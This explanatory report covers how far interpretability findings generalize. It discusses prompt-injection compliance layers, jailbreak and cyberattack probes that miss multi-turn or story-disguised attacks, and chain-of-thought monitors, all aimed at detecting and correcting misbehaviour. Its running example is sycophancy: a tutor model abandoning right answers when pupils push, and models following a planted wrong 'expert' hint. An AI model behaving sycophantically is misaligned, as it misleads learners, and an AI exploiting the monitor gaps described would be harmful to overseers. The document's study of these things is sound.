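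### A stable region with an unstable effect

Prompt injection, in which text in the input tries to override the developer's instructions, provides a test of how well a location holds up when the prompts change. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers that control compliance with such text in five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They took runs in which a model complied and replaced its state at the last token of the prompt with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. The flip rate is the share of complying runs that this turned into resistance. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, it varied as follows:

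| Layer | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |

A probe could tell the attacks from harmless inputs with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The attack was therefore detectable many layers before researchers could use the state to meaningfully control the response. In the full sweep, this control rose sharply from layer 19.

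The flip rate is almost flat from layer 24 onwards, so saying that it "peaks at layer 24" is not very informative. A control experiment distinguishes these layers better. It used prompts that the model sometimes followed and sometimes resisted. At layer 24, substituting the average from resisting runs raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93, while substituting the average from complying runs left it almost unchanged at 0.54. At layers 28 to 32, even the complying average began to produce resistance. Replacements there seem to disrupt compliance whatever they contain, so those layers are a poor place for a targeted correction despite their high flip rates.

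Most of the signal at layer 24 arrives from earlier layers, so the model does not appear to compute its response to the attack there. Replacing only the layer's attention output flipped 21.4% of runs, and replacing only its MLP output flipped the same share. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point of leverage.

None of the five models gave meaningful control before 44% of its depth, and the peak fell between 63% and 91%. Control came late in every model, and the paper treats its location as stable, but in a 36-layer model the peak range would run from about layer 23 to layer 33. Within one model, the peak could also move by several layers between templates. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a window, the unbroken run of layers where the flip rate is at least 75% of its maximum. In Qwen3-4B, the peak stayed at layer 24 when the attack came in a later turn of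 the conversation, but the window started at layer 20 instead of 24.

The 44% limit is less firm than it sounds. In one variation with only 28 complying cases, patching Qwen3-4B at layer 16, which is 44% of the way up, flipped about a third of them, and patching at layer 24 flipped them all.

The size of the effect was much less stable than its location. On the main prompts, changes at the best layer flipped 77 to 92% of complying runs, depending on the model. On two public collections with more varied wording, the highest flip rate in Qwen3-4B was about 12%, although the effect was still absent in the early layers and greatest in the late ones. On two other collections with more uniform wording, the flip rates at layer 24 were 70% and 66%, compared with 13% and 32% for random changes of the same size.

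A developer who relied on the location alone could be badly misled. With a flip rate of 12%, the correction fails in about seven of every eight cases, even at the "right" layer. Wen and colleagues think that averaging over varied prompts blurs the difference between resistance and compliance, so a better replacement state might work where this one didn't. Their explanation has some support, since the flip rate on the varied collections rose to 19% when they used the average from their main prompts. That is still far below 77%, and the weak effect could also mean that these layers control less of the behaviour when the wording varies.

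The results for attacks hidden in retrieved documents show why each depth needs a random control. The flip rate again rose towards the end of the network and reached 43.3% at the last layer, but a random vector of the same size did equally well, so this experiment is no evidence that the late layers matter for these attacks. They still may, because a cleaner replacement state flipped 95.5% of a smaller, separate set of 44 such cases at layer 24. Control from a single position was also much weaker in reasoning models and in models that route each token through only some of their parts, and a single patch did not control agents working over many steps. Newer systems often have several of these features.

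### Where sparse autoencoders fail and where the layer hardly matters

Some tools work only at certain depths. A team that describes a mechanism in terms of sparse autoencoder features needs the autoencoder to preserve what the model was using at that layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test this by replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the remaining layers as usual. From the results they calculate a certificate, which is an upper limit on the original model's average loss in predicting text. With unlimited test data, the limit is

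limit = L + G + Δ × m

Here L is the loss when the model runs on the reconstruction, and G is the average gap between the losses with and without it. The term m is the share of test texts that need features absent from the calibration text, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives the same loss, so a limit above 16.97 bits is useless.

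| Layer of Llama-3-8B | L | G | m | Limit | Test sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | No number is enough |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | No number is enough |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

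The last column gives the first sample size at which a stricter version of the certificate succeeded. Layer 8 also failed, and layer 28 succeeded with 90,000 sequences. Earlier layers did worse partly because their errors pass through more layers, which can amplify them. But the late reconstructions were also more accurate when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the effects only one or two layers further on, so the shorter path doesn't fully explain the difference.

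The failure at layer 16 is narrow and might be reversible. If more calibration text reduced m from 5.2% to below 4.7% and the other terms stayed the same, the limit would fall below 16.97. At layer 30, eight times as much calibration text cut m from 24.7% to 0.3%. Reducing m alone would not fix the failures at layers 4 to 12, because L and G alone exceed the loss of a uniform guess there.

Success means only that the limit beats a uniform guess. With the reconstruction at layer 20, the model's most likely next word matched the original model's 36% of the time, and at layer 30 it matched only 67% of the time. The certificate also covers only average prediction on web text, not the label or causal role of any single feature. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates depended much less on depth. Still, an early-layer feature in Llama-3-8B is weak evidence about what the model does if the model can barely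 function on the reconstruction that contains it.

For some measurements, by contrast, the choice among neighbouring layers makes little difference. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a long piece of mathematical reasoning would end in a correct answer. They tested every layer of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and found that AUROC formed a broad plateau across the upper middle layers of both. It was highest at layer 23 in each model (0.726 in Qwen3-4B and 0.712 in Qwen3-8B), but the interval at that layer overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Combining layers 23 and 24 gave no detectable improvement over layer 23 alone.

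A curve like this suggests that the finding does not depend on the choice of a single layer. There is no good reason to single out layer 23, however, because a second measure of how much usable information each layer held peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger. Subhnil and colleagues also report that padding had shifted their readings to positions up to 512 tokens too early, and they did not rescore the results. The plateau therefore describes readings that were often taken from an earlier step of the reasoning than intended.

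A plateau also does not make a probe more useful. The final probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes, while a classifier using only features of the written text reached 0.78 and 0.77. In the larger model, some wrong answers had gone irretrievably off course partway through, and the probe rated 81% of these as more likely right than wrong. Moving the probe by a layer or two would be unlikely to fix this.

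### The output measure can move the peak

The shape of a depth curve depends partly on how researchers score the output. In the readout at each layer, Mazaheri ranked the name of the passage's language among all 248,320 tokens in the model's vocabulary, then scored that rank in two ways. A rise from 25th place to first adds only 0.0001 on a percentile scale, but about 1.4 on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 25). Changes near the top of the ranking, where the likely answers are, therefore barely show on the percentile scale.

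The choice of scale changed where the result appeared. Mazaheri compared prompts that required the model to identify the language with prompts that didn't. The difference in readability was greatest at layer 26 on the percentile scale and at layer 41 on the logarithmic scale. The choice also affected the patching results. On the logarithmic scale, a patch at layer 39 moved the readout 25 to 38 times as far as the most effective patch below the window. On the percentile scale, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and the intervals included 1, so the same experiment gave no clear evidence of a special depth.

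Whether a test scores one token or a whole reply can change how localized a mechanism appears. In an early experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh looked for the components that carried a hint's influence on the answer. On 35 questions, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect when the score came from the single position where the answers diverged. That was 2.85 times as much as a random set of components matched by layer and type recovered. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one randomly chosen component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

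This was a small development-stage experiment, so the exact ratios are uncertain. One plausible explanation is that scoring every token lets components that matter for almost any text outweigh the hint's influence. If so, the single-position result may be sound as a finding about the choice of answer, but it doesn't extend to everything the model writes.

Even a well-scaled internal readout can predict the model's output poorly. At layer 39, Mazaheri patched the residual stream, the attention output and a single head in turn. On the logarithmic scale, the three patches moved the internal readout by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83. Their effects on the balance between the possible answers differed by a factor of 7.4, from 2.56 for the residual stream to 0.35 for the weakest patch. Patching the residual stream made the model choose the new symbol in 29 of 80 cases, while patching the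 attention output did so in one.

The company's draft claim is based on counting switches from a right option to a wrong one, which the engineers can measure from a single token. But the tutor writes explanations, so a pupil might receive the right letter followed by a paragraph defending the wrong option, and the engineers would count this as a success. They should rerun the sweep with a score for the complete reply and publish that curve beside the one for the letter.

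## Checking whether the mechanism predicts behaviour in real use

Suppose switching off the tutoring company's three heads reduces sycophancy under all 12 templates, and the effect doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. All of this evidence comes from prompts the engineers wrote, and pupils will write different ones. The most important test for the release is therefore whether the engineers can use the mechanism to predict what the tutor will do on inputs unlike those they studied. They should write the prediction down before they run the tutor.

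A reproducible finding can still fail to predict behaviour in real use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where an internal signal might represent gender or only a profession that the model uses as a proxy for it. Both interpretations can be reproducible, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which interpretation justifies an intervention.

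### Two forecasts for the same inputs

1. Fix the model version, the list of heads, and the rule that turns the mechanism into a forecast.
2. Collect inputs of the kinds that users will send, leaving out anything that resembles the prompts used to find the mechanism.
3. Make a second forecast from behaviour alone, for instance from the switch rate on the most similar prompts tested so far, or from the model's confidence in its answers.
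4. Record both forecasts, run the model, and have someone who has seen neither forecast score the results.
5. Compare the errors separately for each kind of input.

Step 3 is there because behavioural tests are usually cheaper. If they forecast just as well, the mechanism adds nothing to the decision. Here is how the comparison might come out for the tutor with its heads switched off (the numbers are invented):

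| New inputs | Switches forecast from the mechanism | Switches forecast from behaviour | Switches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil names a wrong answer late in a long conversation | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Pupil asks "Are you sure?" | 8% | 25% | 31% |
| Pupil names a wrong answer to a history question | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The forecast based on the mechanism is more accurate than the behavioural forecast for long conversations, and the two are equally accurate for history. For "Are you sure?", the mechanism-based forecast is wrong by 23 percentage points because the engineers assumed that the same heads were responsible. Averaging the three rows would favour the behavioural forecast and hide the mechanism's advantage in long conversations.

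### Evidence that a mechanism can improve predictions

The best results in favour of mechanisms come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether the internal variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses to solve a task on ordinary prompts could predict when it would get unusual prompts wrong. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, is easiest to follow on the indirect object task, where the key variable is whether the right name came first or second in the sentence:

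1. On ordinary prompts, find the part of the internal state that carries this variable.
2. Run the new prompt and copy out that part of its state.
3. Insert it into several old prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often the output changes as it should. If the new prompt's answer was the first name, each old prompt should now produce its own first name.

A low count suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same. The table gives six of the ten results as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. The confidence column shows the result for the best of four ways of computing the model's confidence in its output.

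| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Factual recall, new worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
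| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following, reworded template | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on tasks that researchers already understood well. On the multiple-choice exam, which mixes subjects from law to algebra, they knew only how the model handles the format. Output confidence predicted better on that exam's unaltered questions (0.810 against 0.785). It also beat one version of the simulation on longer instruction-following prompts (0.931 against 0.860).

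A probe that doesn't use a causal variable can fail when prompts are reworded. On ordinary indirect object sentences, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.822. On reworded templates, its AUROC fell to 0.444, which means it scored wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than not.

These results support using a mechanism to flag doubtful answers, a narrower use than forecasting how a product will behave. The method needs the internal state for each new prompt, so developers can't use it before launch to estimate how often the tutor will fail. It also needs many extra runs of the model per answer. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer variables had a strong causal effect on the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

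Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, made predictions about whole classes of problems. For 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by how much ablating each one changed the result. The rankings fell into about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from those with it second, so Sun expected the model to treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 as different problems and to be better at one of them. The model did better with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20%.

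A second experiment used logical expressions such as "not (not True)", where brackets never change the answer. The small model phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets lowered its performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the answer, so different circuits were appropriate. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, and its performance held steady. An unstable circuit is therefore a warning only when the task calls for the same computation throughout, and judging whether it does requires knowledge of the task.

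Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of problem, so anyone with the accuracy figures would already have known about the gap. The study also doesn't compare its predictions with purely behavioural ones. A company could reasonably use such a result to decide where to test next. If the circuits for biology and physics questions differed sharply, the tutoring company should test the tutor's behaviour on both.

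A NeurIPS 2026 competition sets a harder version of the problem. Entrants are given a mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports two baselines for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the last input token was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69.23% of the time (±10.13 points). These margins of error are too wide to rank the two baselines, but the results show how much harder prediction is without a worked-out mechanism to start from.

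### Good forecasts from parts that don't cause the behaviour

Predictive success doesn't prove that a mechanism is real. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. A model's answer to a string such as "))((" shows which rule it learned, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

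The researchers used only familiar strings to look for heads whose attention picked out either the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones or the places where they didn't. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, so the heads could be used to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar data before testing it. A similar approach worked for 79 models that turned statements into questions.

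The researchers then removed the pattern by making all the heads attend evenly to every earlier token. This weakened the nesting rule on new strings in models with one type of predictive head, as expected, but strengthened it in models with the other type. The second type had been suppressing the behaviour that its presence predicted. An engineer who mistook these heads for the nesting mechanism and amplified them might have made the model worse at nesting.

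The effect of ablation on familiar inputs also poorly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on new strings substantially, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Some one-layer models classified new strings by the first bracket alone. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from a circuit left over from early in training. If they are right, a circuit that ablation on laboratory prompts cannot detect can control a model's behaviour in real use.

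The tutoring company can't copy this method directly, because the method correlates results across 270 models and the company has only one tutor. The models in the study were also tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to expect. But the company's evidence for its three heads is the same kind of evidence that failed to carry over in the study.

A simplified description of a model can make the model look either less or more capable than it is. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models on nested brackets, then simplified them by using as few as four dimensions to represent the numbers that determine where a head attends. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model almost always made the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar structures, which the original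 handled almost perfectly, it often made mistakes. A different simplification, in which the head attends to a single position, did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

The same thing happened with code-completion models trained on Java. When the researchers simplified one head that helps to copy earlier words, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar input does not always reveal a bad simplification. The company has to test the particular kinds of input it expects.

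### Detectors under changed conditions

Many companies would use a mechanism to detect a problem rather than forecast it, usually by running a probe on every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probes work when conditions change. Their probes read the internal state of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector missed and, in the last column, its false alarms on long, harmless coding requests. The last row gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

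| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in long contexts | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks disguised as stories | False alarms, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long contexts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 1.17 |
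| Probe the team selected | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 1.23 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 0.7 |

The averaged linear probe catches most short attacks but almost none of the long ones, because the scores of the many harmless tokens outweigh those of the few harmful ones. In an invented example, a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, and the 899,900 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each. The average is (500 − 899,900) / 900,000, or about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest, which in this example is 5. It missed only 3.03% of long-context attacks, although it was trained on short contexts alone. Training an attention probe on long contexts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

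Neither remedy helped much with attacks that build up over several turns or hide in a story. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over two fifths of those hidden in a story. Its overall test error was only 2.64% because the team gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but a decision-maker who saw only the overall figure would not see these gaps. Miss rates alone can also mislead. One probe in the study missed no long-context attacks but raised false alarms on 82.14% of the harmless long requests.

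The prompted model is the purely behavioural alternative, since its only input is the text. It did better than the selected probe on multi-turn and disguised attacks and worse on long contexts and known jailbreaks. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted model. Passing the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the prompted model gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of error overlap. A tutoring company could do the same with a probe that detects when pupils push a wrong answer.

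Probes can do much worse than this when their training data is narrow. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal states of seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but they recognized between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in two malicious collections they had not seen. Using a larger model did not prevent this. With one training set, the probe for Llama-3.1-70B recognized 0.5% of one collection and 0.4% of the other.

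To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers kept the form of malicious prompts but made the content harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content, the probes classified 82.7% to 100% correctly. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. The probes seem to have learned the typical phrasing and vocabulary of malicious prompts rather than their harmfulness. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets, with most of its scores above 95%, so running this baseline would have given an early warning.

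Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each of these probes on one harmful collection and one harmless one. Kramár and colleagues used a deliberate mixture that included harmless security questions resembling attacks, which may be why their better probes kept working under so many new conditions. Probes therefore don't inevitably collapse. But nobody could have predicted this collapse from the 98.8%, just as nobody could have predicted from the prompt-injection correction's success on uniform prompts how weak it would be on varied ones.

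### A monitor can work without a known mechanism

A detector's error rates are a separate matter from whether the mechanism is true. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a case close to the tutor's. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning, 398 exam questions, each with a note saying that an expert favoured a wrong option. The model chose that option in 112 cases, including 48 where it had answered correctly without the note.

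A second model then tried to tell whether the note had changed the answer. It saw the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and it was right in all 22 cases of a balanced test. The researchers also tried seven ways of locating the responsible part of the network by patching in activations from runs without the note. They measured how much of the original preference each patch restored:

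restoration = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the expert's option. A patch that acts on the note's effect should restore more in cases where the note changed the answer than in controls where it didn't. This difference appeared only in an initial scan, and it disappeared when the researchers patched the sites they had selected and when they used held-out cases.

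A compact mechanism could still exist. The denominator differs between the two groups, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, and other methods might find it. The monitor scored 22 out of 22, but so would a rule that checked only whether the final answer was the expert's option, so the written reasoning contributed nothing measurable. A company could already use that rule to catch such answers without knowing anything about heads. It would need an answer key, which the tutor has for its practice questions but not for pupils' own questions.

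There can also be some evidence for a mechanism but no reliable measure of the behaviour it should predict. When the same model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws, probes of its internal state could detect whether its reasoning contained certain steps, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. Removing one of the probes' directions changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence of a causal role, although a classifier given only the text did about as well as the probes. But a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

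The tutoring company should therefore keep the evidence that the three heads cause sycophancy in a separate file from the error rates of whatever alerts the teacher. A good result in one file doesn't justify skipping the tests for the other.

### What survives a new model version

Everything so far concerns one set of weights, and the company will want to update the tutor. Early work on whether mechanisms persist as weights change was encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of component behind them, after similar amounts of training text. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm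 stayed the same. This agrees with Trott's finding that the timing of a head's appearance is more consistent than its position.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the match between retrained models head by head. They trained 26 small designs repeatedly from scratch, changing only the random starting weights. Most designs had 50 versions, and the largest, with 124 million parameters, had 5. For each head in one version, they then:

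1. recorded where it attended on a fixed set of prompts;
2. compared that pattern with every head in the same layer of another version, using cosine similarity (1 means identical patterns);
3. kept the best match, and averaged it over all the other versions.

In a typical 8-layer model, average head stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was deeper in models with more layers. Allowing matches from other layers helped only slightly. In the deeper layers, unstable heads also tended to be more important to the model's function than their stable neighbours, so the heads a search is most likely to pick out there may be the least likely to reappear.

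Even 0.70 may overstate the match, since two heads in one version can both be matched to the same head in the other. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and a conversation with a pupil is much longer. However, Bali and colleagues compared where heads attend, not what they cause, so two heads with different attention patterns might still do the same job. Training with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, made the heads much more stable. The residual stream was also more stable than the heads, so if the company expects frequent updates, it has a reason to prefer a direction in the residual stream to a list of heads.

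All three studies used small models, and Bali and colleagues compared models with unrelated starting points. A routine update usually fine-tunes the existing weights, so more of the old mechanism may well survive, but none of the studies measured how much.

### When to run the tests again

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The weights, through retraining, fine-tuning or a supplier's update | Everything, starting with the search |
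| The precision or size of the weights, to save computing costs | The ablation and the forecast; the search too if either result has moved by more than its repeat variation |
| The instructions around the user's message, or the answer format | The template and depth tests, then the forecast |
| The length of conversations, the subjects, the languages or the tools | The forecast and the detector's error rates, on the new kind of input |
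| The detector's training data or threshold | Its misses and false alarms under every condition |
| Nothing the company did, but observed behaviour no longer fits the forecast | The forecast on recent inputs, then whichever earlier test could explain the difference |

The second row is easy to overlook because a compressed model usually scores about the same as the original on standard tests. Friedman and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers in which compression selectively harmed performance on examples that were already hard. A compressed tutor could keep its average accuracy but stop resisting a confident pupil on the questions where it was least sure.

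The last row requires someone to check the system's behaviour in real use. The teacher already reviews a sample of the tutor's conversations, and could count how often the tutor abandons a right answer and compare that with the recorded forecast. If the forecast was 8% and the teacher finds 20 cases in 100 relevant conversations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The company should then stop relying on the mechanism for those conversations until the engineers can explain the difference.

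## Deciding how many templates and prompts are enough

To decide whether a test is large enough, the tutoring company has to count templates and prompts separately. If its engineers put 100 science questions into each of ten templates, they will have 1,000 prompts but only ten ways of phrasing a pupil's message. By adding more questions, they would learn more about those ten phrasings but nothing about any others.

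### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem decades before anyone tested language models. Suppose an experimenter shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to hundreds of volunteers and finds that they read the nouns faster. With so many volunteers, the difference is unlikely to depend on who took part, but it may depend on which words were used, since three or four unusually easy nouns could produce it. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers make it when they treat their volunteers as a sample from a population but treat their words as if no others existed, and then draw conclusions about language in general.

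In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that allowed for variation in only people or only words. In extreme cases, these tests could give at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when there was little variation.

Adding volunteers doesn't make up for testing only a few words. In *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, Mitterer (2022) raised this objection to a study that emailed more than 250,000 people under names associated with Black or White senders. The study used only ten names. Its researchers had repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn, but Mitterer recommends a model that treats the names as a sample of possible names. The tutoring company would have a similar problem with ten templates, however many questions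 it put into them.

Yarkoni (2022), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, extends the argument to everything researchers mean to generalize over. Yarkoni treats a variable as fixed if it must stay the same for a second study to count as a replication, and as random if it is drawn from a larger population and can change. Psychologists usually treat participants as random, but Yarkoni observes that few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when their conclusions clearly extend beyond the ones they studied.

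Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on the Stroop effect, in which people respond more slowly when a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Every experiment had the same true effect and 4,000 trials, but the trials came from only 20 new volunteers, 200 from each. When the analysis ignored differences between volunteers, the 95% interval from any one experiment missed most of the other experiments' estimates.

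*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt variants as random, because the conclusion should also cover items and variants that the researchers might have drawn. It treats the model as fixed, because people choose a model deliberately. This approach suits the tutoring company's deployment decision, since the company wants a conclusion about all the wordings its pupils use, but only for the model version it plans to release.

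How an analysis treats templates can change published conclusions about language models. An earlier study turned each of 100 school mathematics questions into a template and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The study reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants and presented this as evidence of limits in their reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models. It allowed each template its own difficulty and measured uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

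The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and after adjusting for this, the drop remained significant in only four of those eight models. The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse, since a test with 100 templates can miss a small drop. A similar drop in many models would not be conclusive either, because all the models answered variants of the same 100 questions.

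The company measured repeat variation with a bootstrap that redrew prompts within one template. To estimate how a result would vary with new wordings, it has to redraw whole templates, each with all its prompts.

### What 1,000 prompts are worth

Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency by the within-template correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between templates. At 0, the template makes no difference. At 1, every prompt in a template gives the same result. With k templates and m prompts in each, the variance of the average result is

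variance = (variance between templates) / k + (variance within templates) / (k × m)

More prompts per template shrink only the second term. Written as a number of independent prompts, the formula becomes

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of prompts. For ten templates of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 30.7, or about 33. The 1,000 prompts carry as much information about the average as 33 prompts that each had a template of their own.

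The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but it isn't extreme. If 80% of prompts succeed overall, a correlation of 0.3 means that when one prompt fails, another prompt from the same template has a 44% chance of failing instead of 20%. The table shows the effective number for each design and the approximate margin of error for a success rate of 80%.

| Templates | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Effective number | Margin of error |
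|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 | ±15 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 | ±14 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

With ten templates, going from 100 prompts to 10,000 barely improves the estimate. Spreading 1,000 prompts over 100 templates instead of ten makes it almost three times as precise. An analyst who treated the 1,000 prompts from ten templates as independent would report a margin of error of ±2.5 points, when the real margin was about ±14.

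The result depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.05, the same 1,000 prompts count as 168 independent prompts, and at 1 they count as 10. The engineers can estimate the correlation from their own results, though ten templates will give only a rough figure. They shouldn't assume it is zero, given the evidence that models can use different circuits for different templates.

### How many templates to test

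An average can look good while some templates fail badly, so the company also needs to know how many untested templates might fail. Suppose a share f of all templates would fail. If the engineers draw n templates at random, the chance that every one of them passes is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 26% of templates fail, the chance that ten randomly chosen templates all pass is 0.74¹⁰, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make ten passes even less likely. After ten passes, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 26% of templates fail. The same calculation gives the other limits.

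| Templates tested, all passing | Share of templates that may still fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of templates gives nearly the same answer. These are upper limits, and the true share may be zero. But passing all 12 of the company's templates would not rule out failure on one wording in five. Applying the formula to 1,000 prompts as if they were independent would give a limit of 0.3%.

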